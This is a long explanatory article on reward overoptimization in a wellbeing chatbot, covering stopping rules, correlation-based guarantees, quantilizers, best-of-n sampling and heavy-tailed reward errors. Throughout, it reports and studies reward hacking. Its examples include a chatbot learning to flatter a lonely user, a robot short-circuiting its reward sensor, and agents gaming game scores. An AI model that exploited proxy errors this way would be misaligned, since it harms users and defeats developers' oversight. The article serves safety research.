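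A reward is a direction in this space. Moving the policy in that direction raises the reward fastest, and moving it at right angles leaves the reward unchanged. Part of a reward may not affect how policies compare, such as ten points added to every reply, and Karwowski and colleagues remove this part by projecting the reward onto the dimensions of the polytope. For the lonely user, the plain, attentive and flattering replies score 0, 1 and 2. Here, projecting the reward means subtracting the mean, which gives (−1, 0, 1), a vector of length √2. Moving the policy in this direction shifts probability from the plain reply to the flattering one.

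The angle θ between the projected score and the projected true reward measures how much they disagree. At 0° they rank all policies identically. At 90°, moving exactly in the score's direction leaves the true reward unchanged, and at 180° they point in opposite directions.

### Why true reward falls only after a turn

Suppose training always moves in the direction that raises the score fastest. If it starts inside the polytope, it first moves in a straight line along the projected score. During this stage, the true reward changes in proportion to cos θ, so it rises steadily as long as θ is below 90°.

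The path can't stay straight forever, because no probability can drop below zero. When it hits the boundary of the polytope, it turns and follows the boundary in whatever direction still raises the score. The true reward may then start to fall, because the new direction can lead away from it. It may also keep rising, but the path usually meets many boundaries. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the score's gain per unit of movement shrinks as the path bends further from the score's own direction. A fall in true reward therefore becomes more likely later in training.

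In a milder version of the lonely user's case, the true effect rises and then falls during training. Suppose the flattering reply has a true effect of +0.5 instead of −5, so that it is better than the plain reply but worse than the attentive one. The angle θ is then exactly 60°. Training first moves probability from the plain reply to the flattering one and leaves the attentive reply at 29%. This raises the true effect from 0.295 to 0.645, by which time the plain reply has disappeared. After that, the score can rise only if the flattering reply replaces the attentive one, which lowers the true effect to 0.5.

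### The stopping rule

Let α be the angle between the next training step and the direction of the score. The developer knows only that the direction of the true reward lies within an angle θ of the score. In the worst case, it lies on the far side of the score from the step, at an angle of α + θ to the step. The step can lower the true reward only if this sum is more than 90°.

The condition α + θ > 90° is the same as cos α < sin θ, and the developer can calculate cos α. The score gained per unit of distance moved equals cos α times the length of the projected score. The rule is therefore to stop before the first step for which

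(gain in score) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the projected score)

On a path that starts inside the polytope, α is zero at first, so the slope on the left begins at the full length of the projected score. The developer stops when the slope has dropped to a fraction sin θ of its first value. At θ = 30° that fraction is one half, and at 60° it is 87%, so a less accurate score requires an earlier stop. Beyond 90°, no step is safe. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality reversed, which would end training before the first step. The formal statement of the rule, Corollary 1, has it the right way round.)

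In the milder example, the slope is 1.41 until the plain reply disappears and 0.71 afterward. With θ = 60°, the threshold is 1.22, so the developer stops when the slope drops, where the true effect is highest on the path. If flattery were exactly as good as attention, with an effect of +1, θ would be 30° and the threshold 0.71. The rule would then barely allow training to continue, and the true effect would stay level.

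The theorem behind the rule also shows that whenever the slope is below the threshold, at least one possible true reward within θ of the score would fall, so no later stopping point on the path could be safe for all of them. The slope declines steadily under steepest ascent. If it doesn't under another method, the developer may stop too soon, but true reward still never falls. Overestimating θ has the same effect.

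### What pessimism costs

The rule stops training before any true reward within θ of the score could decline, but most of these rewards would have kept rising. For example, a different user might find questions a burden and warmth a comfort, so that the attentive reply has an effect of −0.5 and the flattering one +0.5. For this user θ is also 60°, so the developer stops at the same point, where the true effect is 0.21. Further training would have raised it to 0.5, but the developer cannot distinguish this user from the earlier one using only the score and θ.

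Karwowski and colleagues also limit how far the stopped policy can fall short of the best possible one. When both rewards have length one, the shortfall (called regret) is at most

D − m cos θ

where D is the largest distance between any two points in the polytope and m is the distance from the starting policy to the stopping point. The best policy can be at most D ahead of the start, and training has already gained m cos θ. This gain is exact only on the straight part of the path, since a step after a turn may gain less. In the milder example the bound allows a shortfall of 0.65 in true effect, and the actual shortfall is 0.36, because always giving the attentive reply would achieve 1. For long tasks the bound says little, because D can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

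Instead of stopping early, a developer can use the same geometry to set a penalty. The penalty subtracts from the score tan θ times the distance the policy has moved at right angles to the score, measured from the center of the polytope in the three-reply case. Maximizing the penalized score finds the policy with the best worst-case reward in the whole polytope, not only along one training path. In the milder example, that policy gives the attentive reply a third of the time and the flattering reply two thirds of the time, close to the 29% and 71% at the stopping point.

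### Tests in small simulated worlds

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in simulated environments with up to 512 states. Some were grids that an agent crosses, including one with a cliff it might slip off, and others were branching trees or worlds with random transitions. In each environment, they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and blended the two to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. They varied the optimization pressure in two ways and got very similar results.

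This produced 30,400 data points. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. Larger angles were associated with larger drops and earlier peaks, while the number of states made no clear difference. The 19.3% depends on how the researchers sampled their rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often a wellbeing score would fail.

With the stopping rule, true reward never dropped. But stopping early gave up, on average, between 10% and 44% of true reward, depending on the environment, which Karwowski and colleagues found somewhat surprising. The table gives the losses for one of their two training methods.

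| Environment | Average loss of true reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Grid with rewards at the exits | 29% | 21% |
| Grid with penalties off a random path | 41% | 36% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

Results varied widely around the average. In the cliff world, a quarter of runs lost more than 70%, while in some runs the rule left true reward higher than full training did. About four fifths of all runs had no drop to prevent, so stopping early could only reduce their reward. Among runs with a drop, a line the researchers fitted suggests that stopping early helped on average only when the drop exceeded about a fifth of the distance between the worst and best policies. They recommend the rule for cases where avoiding a decline matters much more than good performance.

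The losses were smaller when θ was small. The researchers had chosen both rewards, so they could calculate θ exactly, which no developer of a wellbeing score can do.

### Measuring a chatbot's behavior

No one appears to have published a test of this rule on a language model. Developers who automatically stop language-model training use other signals. *EvalStop* (2026), for example, stops training when an evaluation score falls several times in a row.

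One obstacle is estimating the occupancy measure. For a single reply, it is the probability of each reply to each message. Over a conversation, it also depends on how users respond, so a developer would have to estimate it by running many conversations. Karwowski and colleagues warn that such estimates may be expensive and noisy. For a score that covers several weeks, the state would also have to include what happens to users between conversations.

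The rule can also be too strict when there are many possible replies, because the length of the projected score depends on every possible string of text, including gibberish. Suppose there were a billion strings, only a thousand of them sensible replies, and scores varied about as much among the sensible replies as among the rest. If training moved probability only among the sensible replies, cos α would be at most about √(1,000/1,000,000,000), or 0.001. The rule would forbid even the first step unless θ were below 0.06°. A real chatbot has far more possible replies, so although the guarantee would still hold, the rule would leave almost no room for training.

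Readers raised related doubts in the comments on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the blog post that introduced the paper. One guessed that the rule would stop training too early to be useful, since some conceivable true reward always suffers. Another replied that a limit on θ excludes the most opposed rewards. This is right, but in high dimensions even a modest angle allows a great many others. A third commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning on language models is probably very unlike steepest ascent through a polytope. That weakens the geometric explanation of the curves Gao and colleagues found, but the theorem itself applies to any two policies, however they were trained.

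### Why a correlation in user data is not cos θ

A developer might try to estimate θ by following up with users, measuring the correlation between score and benefit, and treating it as cos θ. But a correlation in user data weights each reply by how often it occurs, while the angle weights every combination of state and action equally. One of the paper's authors explained in the comments that two rewards can therefore look close in observed behavior and still have a large angle between them.

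The difference can be large, as it is for the original lonely user, on whom flattery has an effect of −5. Under the reference policy, score and true effect have a correlation of 0.34, the cosine of 70°. But θ is actually 141°, because its calculation gives the flattering reply a weight of one third instead of 1%.

A developer who assumed that θ was 70° would stop when the slope fell below 94% of its first value. But the slope would stay at its full value while steepest ascent replaced every plain reply with a flattering one, so the rule would allow all of those changes. By the time the developer stopped, the true effect would have fallen from 0.24 to −3.26. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the real angle is larger than the assumed θ, the result can be as bad as unrestricted training.

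The problem is worse with a small sample, which might contain no flattering replies. Score and benefit would then agree perfectly in the sample, the estimate of θ would be zero, and the rule would let training continue until the chatbot always flattered.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove a more general version of this point. A reward model can have a low error on its data and lead to a policy with large regret, mainly because training changes which situations the policy encounters. A sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but no single error level is low enough in every case.

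Even a slight error in the score can lead to a bad outcome when the score rewards a means to an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a similar geometry and gives an example in which a proxy attaches a small reward to an intermediate goal. The policy that maximizes the proxy stays at that goal and never reaches the final one. If a wellbeing score rewarded users for rehearsing a difficult conversation with the chatbot's help, optimizing it could likewise keep them rehearsing so that they never have the conversation.

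True reward may never rise at all. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy based on surface features of its answers. The proxy score climbed until the answers reached their length limit. The true reward stayed near zero and was almost uncorrelated with the proxy, so a stopping rule would have had no early gain to preserve.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ directly where a developer has an expensive but reliable way to judge true reward, such as expert review. For wellbeing, the experts would have to judge replies that the chatbot seldom gives and foresee their effects on users. The researchers also propose training until the threshold, collecting enough feedback to improve the score and reduce θ, and then resuming training. They prove that this procedure reaches the best policy if each round of feedback brings the score closer to the true reward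 and comes with a correct limit on θ. Ye and Benton similarly pause for fresh expert feedback, but they don't calculate an angle or offer a guarantee.

### A guarantee based on correlation

The closest later work starts from the correlation that developers can actually observe. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, let r be the correlation between the score and the true reward under the reference policy, and require only that it be positive. For any new policy that gives no reply the reference policy could not give, they prove that

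true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ score gain − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) ]

Both gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy. The factor √(1 − r²) corresponds to sin θ in the stopping rule. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average density ratio under the new policy, minus one. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so making a rare reply common increases χ² much more than it increases KL divergence.

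For the original lonely user, with r = 0.34, this works well. The KL-penalized policy at β = 1.5 is guaranteed to raise the true effect by at least 0.036 and actually raises it by 0.048. The policy with the largest guaranteed gain is attentive 93% of the time and flattering 7%. Its true effect is 0.60, about twice the highest value a KL penalty achieves.

The guarantee still depends on knowing r. In a sample without any flattering replies, r would appear to be 1, the penalty would be zero, and the formula would predict that true reward rises in step with the score. Since the reference policy flatters 1% of the time, a developer would have to follow up on about 1,000 conversations to learn the effects of ten flattering replies. Correlation also doesn't capture everything that matters in training. Under a KL penalty, the change in true reward equals the covariance, under the reference policy,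 between true reward and the density ratio, so a few rare, high-scoring replies can determine that change. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses covariances of this kind to compare rewards.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in five settings, one of them a language model with a gold reward. Training without a penalty cut the gold reward from 16.4 to 9.2. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and the best χ² penalty to 16.9, so the choice between the two mattered far less than using one at all. They chose each penalty's strength by checking the gold reward.

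In the other four settings, where actions affect what happens next, what the penalty measured mattered more. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step drove patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in such tasks, penalizing changes in individual actions cannot guarantee an improvement, whereas penalizing changes in the occupancy measure can rule out a decline. They expect the distinction to matter for chatbots trained on whole conversations, where slightly more flattery in each reply could gradually change what a user comes back to talk about.

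## Quantilization: choosing at random among the better replies

A quantilizer picks at random from the best few percent of the actions a person might take. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a 2016 workshop paper while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, illustrates the problem with a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer limits the density ratio of every reply, so its basic guarantee holds even if the score is worthless. The guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues proved limits an average of the density ratio, and a developer must know how well the score correlates with true reward to use it.

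### The rule and its two theorems

A quantilizer needs a reference policy, a score and a fraction q. It ranks all possible replies from highest to lowest score, then goes down the list adding up their reference probabilities until the total reaches q. If a reply would take the total past q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts. The quantilizer discards the rest and divides the probabilities it kept by q so that they add up to one.

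For the lonely user at q = 0.1, the flattering reply ranks first and contributes its 1% probability, and the attentive reply fills the other 9%. Dividing by 0.1 gives a 10% chance of the flattering reply and a 90% chance of the attentive one. At q = 1 the quantilizer is the reference policy, and as q approaches zero it always gives the highest-scoring reply that the reference policy could produce.

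Taylor's first result concerns harm. Suppose each reply y does some harm c(y), zero or more, that the score leaves out. The quantilizer never gives y a probability above p_ref(y)/q. Multiplying by c(y) and adding up over all replies gives

Σ p_new(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p_ref(y) c(y)

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore does at most ten times as much harm on average as the reference policy, and one with q = 0.01 at most a hundred times as much. This holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. A policy that makes even one reply more than 1/q times as likely has no such guarantee, because that reply might be the only harmful one.

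The second result is that no other policy with the same cap on the density ratio has a higher average score. The cap limits each reply's probability to p_ref(y)/q. If a policy keeps a high-scoring reply below its limit while giving some probability to a lower-scoring one, shifting some probability to the higher-scoring reply raises the average score without exceeding any limit. No such improvement is possible only when every reply above some score threshold is at its limit and every reply below it has probability zero, which is the quantilizer. A commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers*, an introductory blog post, considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work because developers already had the KL penalty for keeping a policy near a safe one. The theorem applies when a developer can name a safe policy but knows nothing about which replies are harmful.

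The two results combine into a floor under true reward if the score sometimes overrates a reply but never underrates one. Let k be the average overrating under the reference policy. Then

true reward ≥ average score − k/q

### The lonely user, with a quantilizer

| q | Plain | Attentive | Flattering | Average score | True effect | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0 |
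| 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 2% | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 97% | 3.3% | 1.03 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.10 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | −5 | 4.61 |

The best quantilizer raises the true effect to 0.80, while the best KL-penalized policy reaches only about 0.29. The score overrates the flattering reply by 7 points, and that reply makes up 1% of the reference, so k is 0.07. At q = 0.3 the floor is 1.03 − 0.23, or 0.80. This equals the true effect because all the overrating is in the top-ranked reply, where it does the most harm.

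The KL penalty does worse because its density ratio grows exponentially with the score. To reach the same average score of 1.03, a KL-penalized policy has to make the flattering reply 20 times as likely, so it flatters a fifth of the time and has a true effect of −0.37. The quantilizer makes the attentive and flattering replies each 3.3 times as likely, no matter how much higher the flattering one scores. The KL-penalized policy is closer to the reference in KL divergence (0.85 nats against 1.20), so a developer who judged safety by that measure would choose the worse policy.

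The quantilizer's advantage depends on flattery being rare in the reference policy. Suppose the plain reply keeps its 70%, and flattery takes some of the attentive reply's share. With flattery at 3%, the quantilizer at q = 0.3 still raises the true effect from 0.12 to 0.40, while any amount of KL-penalized training leaves the user worse off. At 5%, the quantilizer makes no difference. At 10%, it lowers the true effect from −0.3 to −1.0, so a chatbot that already flatters this often is a bad starting point for any q below 1.

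### When a quantilizer is the right tool

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out which kinds of error a quantilizer handles well. He divides true reward into the score and a part the score omits, and assumes that the omitted part averages no worse than −k under the reference policy. The idea is that people may forget to mention something in their instructions but will still act on it.

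If the hidden part is never positive, so that the score can overrate a reply but not underrate it, Taylor's theorems apply and a quantilizer has the best possible guarantee. If the hidden part can be hugely positive but only moderately negative, the best guarantee comes from either always choosing the top-scoring reply or copying the reference policy. If it can be huge in both directions, only copying has any guarantee, because a great benefit in one reply may offset a great harm in another, and a policy that changes how often each is chosen may keep the harm and lose the benefit.

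Wellbeing scores surely underrate some replies. A reply that gently questions the user's version of a quarrel would score low on a measure of contentment, even if it did lasting good, and a quantilizer would tend to discard it. Carey extends the guarantee to scores that underrate replies by at most c, but this lowers the guaranteed floor by c(1 − q)/q. For the lonely user at q = 0.3, the floor falls from 0.80 to 0.33 if replies may be underrated by up to 0.2 points, and below zero if they may be underrated by up to 0.5. The actual effect on the user may be much better than the floor, but the developer can no longer guarantee that.

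### Tests in games and simulated worlds

Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks whose scores can be gamed. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley should reach the finish line quickly, but the score rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel far without falling, but the score rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the score is the game's own, but the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce indefinitely.

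People supplied the reference behavior by playing 901 runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of pinball. For several values of q, Carey kept the top-scoring fraction q of the runs and trained neural networks to imitate them. He compared these networks with networks that imitated all the runs and with reinforcement learning agents that maximized the score.

In all three tasks, the reinforcement learning agents gamed the score and earned little true reward, and the quantilizers did better. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also beat plain imitation by a wide margin, but those with larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong.

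The results also don't match the theory, because only pinball meets the condition that the score never underrates a run, yet quantilization did best in Hopper. One likely reason is that people who leaned forward in Hopper also tended to perform well, so the top-scoring runs were good ones. Sample size may matter too. The top 1% is 38 runs in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in pinball, and a network can't learn much from four games. For a wellbeing chatbot, the most important comparison is with imitation, because the developer already has the reference policy and can deploy it without further training.

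Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied rewards that are accurate almost everywhere but badly inflated in a few places. One of their examples is a house robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. They prove that without some assumption about which rewards are corrupt, no method can do much better than the worst one. They also consider an agent that explores, picks a state at random from all those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays in it.

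If rewards lie between 0 and 1, high rewards are common, and a fraction f of states is corrupt, this agent loses on average at most

1 − (1 − √f)²

of the reward that a fully informed agent could earn in each step. With 0.1% of states corrupt, the loss is at most about 0.06. The best threshold under these assumptions is 1 − √f. A higher one would leave better honest states in the pool but fewer of them, so the corrupt ones would make up a larger share.

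Everitt and colleagues tested the agent in a small grid. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and one, two or four good tiles had a true reward of 0.9. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method, and its softmax version picks actions at random with odds that grow exponentially with their estimated value.

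| Good tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Picking at random helped a lot when good tiles outnumbered the corrupt one. But results varied widely between runs, because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays on it. The theory's recommended threshold for a grid of this size, 0.8, was the worst of the three when there was only one good tile. That grid doesn't satisfy the assumption that high rewards are common.

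Softmax also chooses at random, but it failed. Everitt and colleagues explain why with an example in which one action leads to a good state and many lead to a corrupt one. Softmax chooses among actions, so it nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, whereas their agent chooses between the two states with equal probability. A quantilizer over replies would not have this protection. If a chatbot can flatter in a hundred ways, each counts separately, and the chance of flattery depends on their combined probability under the reference policy. A developer could sort replies into kinds and choose among the kinds, but would then have to decide in advance which replies are alike.

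### Best-of-n as a practical quantilizer

*Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. However, language models have made quantilizers easy to build for single replies. A commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* outlines how to sample replies from a model you trust, score them to find the cutoff for the top fraction q, and then keep drawing until a reply scores above the cutoff. This takes about 1/q draws per reply.

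The same commenter thinks best-of-n is almost as good and simpler. It caps the density ratio at n, because a reply can win only if at least one of the n draws produces it, and the chance of that is at most n times its reference probability. Best-of-n therefore has the same guarantee on harm as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. When no replies tie, the exact density ratio is

n × F^(n−1)

where F is the share of reference replies that score lower. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) estimates this ratio from samples of the reference model alone.

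Best-of-10 makes the best reply ten times as likely, a reply at the 90th percentile 3.9 times as likely, and a median reply 0.02 times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes every reply in the top tenth ten times as likely and drops the rest. Best-of-10 still takes 35% of its replies from below the top tenth, so its average score is lower for the same cap. For the lonely user with a cap of 5, the true effect is 0.54 with best-of-n and 0.70 with the quantilizer. One method in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) softens best-of-n by choosing among the n draws with odds that rise with the score, and it obeys the same cap.

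Nobody seems to have published a test of quantilization under that name on a language model in 2025 or 2026. The most similar recent method is in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which starts from a safe policy and a policy already trained to maximize reward. The method caps the density ratio between the two at a chosen bound and rescales the result. A calibration procedure uses data to set the bound so that estimated risk stays below a target. If no bound meets the target, the system uses the safe policy.

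Capping the density ratio can improve a KL-penalized policy. For the lonely user at β = 0.5, a cap of 3, applied before rescaling, reduces flattery from 16% to 3.5% and raises the true effect from −0.17 to 0.56. A developer who has already trained a policy could therefore add a cap afterward, as long as the policy and the original model are both available to compare.

### Choosing q

Taylor's theorems don't determine the value of q, which critics see as a serious gap. As q falls from 1 to 0.3, the lonely user's situation steadily improves. By q = 0.06 the benefit is gone, although the score has risen throughout.

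One way to choose q is to maximize the floor, which is the average score minus k/q. For the lonely user, any estimate of k between 0.01 and 0.31 gives q = 0.3, so a rough estimate would be enough. Real chatbots have many more than three possible replies, so their best q would shift gradually with k. A developer could also choose r, the largest average overrating that seems tolerable, and set q to k/r.

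Both methods require an estimate of k. As with the angle θ in the stopping rule, an estimate from a small sample can be wrong. If the sample contained no flattering replies, k would appear to be zero and the formula would give the smallest possible q. But k is easier to estimate than θ, since it concerns only replies that the reference policy gives. Even without an estimate of k, the developer knows that harm will grow by a factor of at most 1/q.

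Another commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* suggests sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of the top tenth, because the highest scores are the least trustworthy. For the lonely user, skipping the top 1% and using the next 29% would give the attentive reply every time. But this works only if the harm is concentrated at the very top. If the harm could be anywhere, skipping the top lowers the score and leaves the worst-case harm unchanged.

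### Twenty turns instead of one

The cap applies to whatever the quantilizer ranks. If it ranks single replies, the caps on each reply multiply over the conversation. With q = 0.1, a 20-turn conversation can become 10^20 times as likely as under the reference policy, which makes the guarantee on harm useless. According to MIRI, Taylor herself showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

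Conversations with the extreme ratio remain very improbable, but more ordinary ones also matter. Suppose a user becomes dependent if at least three of 20 replies are flattering. Under the reference policy, which flatters in 1% of replies, this happens in 0.1% of conversations. At q = 0.1, each reply is ten times as likely to flatter, and the harm occurs in 32% of conversations, about 320 times as many. Even at q = 0.3, the best setting for a single reply, 2.8% of conversations reach three flattering replies, almost 30 times as many as under the reference policy.

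Ranking whole conversations restores the original guarantee, with a cap of 1/q for the whole conversation. This is hard with a live user, because choosing among the top tenth would take about ten complete conversations and the user has only one. Simulated users could take part in the others, but the developer would then have to trust the simulation. Alternatively, the developer can spread the cap evenly over the turns. A total cap of ten over 20 turns allows a ratio of only 1.12 per turn, so the chatbot could discard only the lowest-scoring 11% of replies at each turn. The lonely user's average benefit per reply would rise from 0.24 to 0.27.

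Capping each turn would be enough if the harm from separate turns simply added up and the chatbot's replies didn't change what users wrote next. Ten times the harm per turn would then mean ten times the total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to tasks with many steps and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so the computation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But it relies on a similar assumption, that costs at different steps are independent. Dependence on a chatbot violates this assumption, since a flattering reply probably affects someone differently if they have already had nine.

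### How much a quantilizer can gain

A quantilizer can also be seen as a weak maximizer. Among 1/q random draws from the reference policy, about one will fall in the top fraction q. Identifying it takes log2(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits at q = 0.1 and 10 at q = 0.001. A maximizer limited to that many bits of choice among these draws would score about as well as the quantilizer. Some critics conclude that quantilization merely restricts a system's output, which they consider a poor safeguard.

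The comparison is right about the score, but the guarantee on harm depends on where the options come from. A maximizer that can pick any short instruction may find one that leads to something the reference policy would almost never do. A maximizer that picks among ten draws from a trusted policy is doing best-of-10 sampling, which makes any reply at most ten times as likely as it is under that policy (a density ratio of at most ten).

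*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a blog post on building quantilizers from language models, also questions whether quantilization uses compute efficiently. The number of samples grows with 1/q, but the gain in bits grows only with the logarithm of 1/q, so a larger model or longer training would probably achieve more with the same compute. The post also argues that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. A commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other ways of optimizing, for tasks where the reference is safe and a little filtering is enough. The commenter also suggests that training a second model on the filtered replies might avoid the need for so many samples. That model would no longer be guaranteed to respect the cap, because it could generalize from the filtered replies in ways the filter never allowed.

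A little filtering may well be enough to help a lonely user. The user doesn't need a reply that only one person in a million could write, and in the example, just 1.7 bits of filtering shift the replies from mostly plain to mostly attentive.

### Whose replies to start from

Since a quantilizer multiplies the reference policy's harm, the choice of reference matters at least as much as q. An ordinary chatbot is a questionable choice if its earlier training already rewarded replies that people liked. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests using a model trained on human writing, with a prompt that presents the author as a good person describing how to do the task. The post notes that the model might then imitate someone who only believes they are good. In a wellbeing chatbot, that could mean imitating a friend who confidently gives terrible advice.

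A model trained on replies by experienced counselors would probably be a safer reference. Suppose counselors gave the lonely user an attentive reply 60% of the time and the flattering reply only 0.1% of the time. The average effect would be 0.60 with no optimization, and a quantilizer with q = 0.6 would raise it to 0.99. Lowering q to 0.1 would also do less damage, with an effect of 0.94 compared with 0.40 when the ordinary chatbot is the reference.

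The guarantee would apply to the model's replies, though, and a model trained on counselors' transcripts can produce replies that no counselor would give. Carey makes a similar point about his own quantilizers, which had only samples of human behavior to learn from. So the developer would have to measure k on the model's replies. Counseling also has conditions that a chatbot lacks, such as sessions that end after an hour and a professional who remembers last week's session and can refer the client to someone else. "Tell me more about that" may be a good reply in a weekly session but a poor one for somebody writing to a chatbot for the fifth hour that night.

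MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Conversations with people in crisis may be like this even when counselors write the replies. If one common reply helps many people greatly and another harms a few severely, the reference policy can look good on average. A quantilizer with a slightly wrong score might make the harmful reply up to 1/q times as likely and discard the helpful one. For such conversations, a developer could set q to 1, which keeps the counselors' replies in their original proportions.

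## The case that a limit does not protect

A cap or penalty on KL divergence protects users only if a chatbot that stays close to the reference model can do little damage. Skeptics doubt this because KL divergence is an average, which can stay small even if a few replies, or the replies to a few users, change drastically. Staying close also gives little protection if the reference model already harms people.

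### Extreme scores at almost no distance

Suppose ordinary replies score close to zero, but one reply, which the reference policy gives once in a million times, scores 10,000 by mistake. Training then raises its probability to 1%. The KL divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) = 0.08 nats

and the average score has risen by 100. In the earlier example, the lonely user's chatbot did best at a similar distance, 0.06 nats. Here that distance brings an enormous score and no benefit, since 99% of users get the same replies as before.

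A KL penalty of ordinary strength would not prevent this. It lets training multiply the odds between two replies by e^(score gap/β), so β would have to be about 1,100 to keep the faulty reply's probability at 1%. At that value, a one-point gap between ordinary replies would change their odds by less than 0.1%, so the chatbot would learn almost nothing useful from the score.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can happen whenever the score is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score above t falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. They treat the score as the sum of true value and an error. If the error makes the score heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target score and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. If true value is light-tailed, a KL divergence that small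 cannot raise it noticeably. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a threshold t and scale up all replies that score above it until their total probability is c/t. Each of them adds more than t, so the average score rises by about c. The KL cost is at most about

(c/t) × ln[ 1 / P(score > t) ]

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks toward zero as t rises.

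For example, suppose scores exceed t with probability 1/t³. A one-in-a-million reply then scores 100, and using it to raise the average by one point takes 0.08 nats of KL divergence. A one-in-a-trillion reply scores 10,000, and using it for the same increase takes only 0.002 nats. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the rarer reply takes more divergence instead. The two replies score 4.8 and 7.0, and the same increase takes 2.4 and 3.5 nats, respectively.

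The argument applies to language models because the score depends only on the finished text. A policy that writes one token at a time can reproduce any reweighting of finished texts, including the one this argument uses.

The conclusion reverses if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if true value has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises it without limit. Because true value never peaks, stopping early only loses benefit.

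They obtain the same contrast for a system that picks at random among replies above a score threshold, as a quantilizer does. With sufficiently heavy-tailed error, the average true value of the selected replies returns to the reference model's average as the threshold rises. A very small q would therefore give users no improvement over the reference model. A moderate q is safer, since it makes the faulty reply at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference model.

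The result can also be worse than no gain. If the one-in-a-million reply did harm of 1,000 on the scale of the lonely user's example, raising its probability to 1% would lower the average true effect by 10, and the KL divergence would still be 0.08 nats.

### Would training find the extreme replies?

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training produces them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the score and the KL divergence will more likely rise together, so true value could rise too. They worry more about a fixed KL cap. They argue informally that a policy at its cap can raise the score by making its gamed replies more extreme, or by giving up quality in its other replies to leave more of the allowed KL divergence for gaming. Once the score is very high, ordinary quality adds so little to it that training would sacrifice quality.

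A training run can also reinforce only the replies it samples. A run that generates a million replies has a 37% chance of never producing a particular one-in-a-million reply. The danger is greater if many different texts get absurdly high scores, or if a mildly overrated reply leads step by step to worse ones.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts that a small chatbot had generated. The scores looked roughly normal in two of the three tests, but the result for Starling on random strings was ambiguous. The test on generated texts is more relevant, because no sensible reference policy produces random strings.

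Sampling can miss very rare texts, so the researchers also used a search algorithm to find strings that Starling overrates. A policy that output the best string found 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.4 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Best-of-60,000 sampling would raise it far more with a KL divergence of only about 10 nats. These reward models did not have the errors that the theorem requires, which are extreme and can be exploited with little KL divergence. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and newer reward models may differ.

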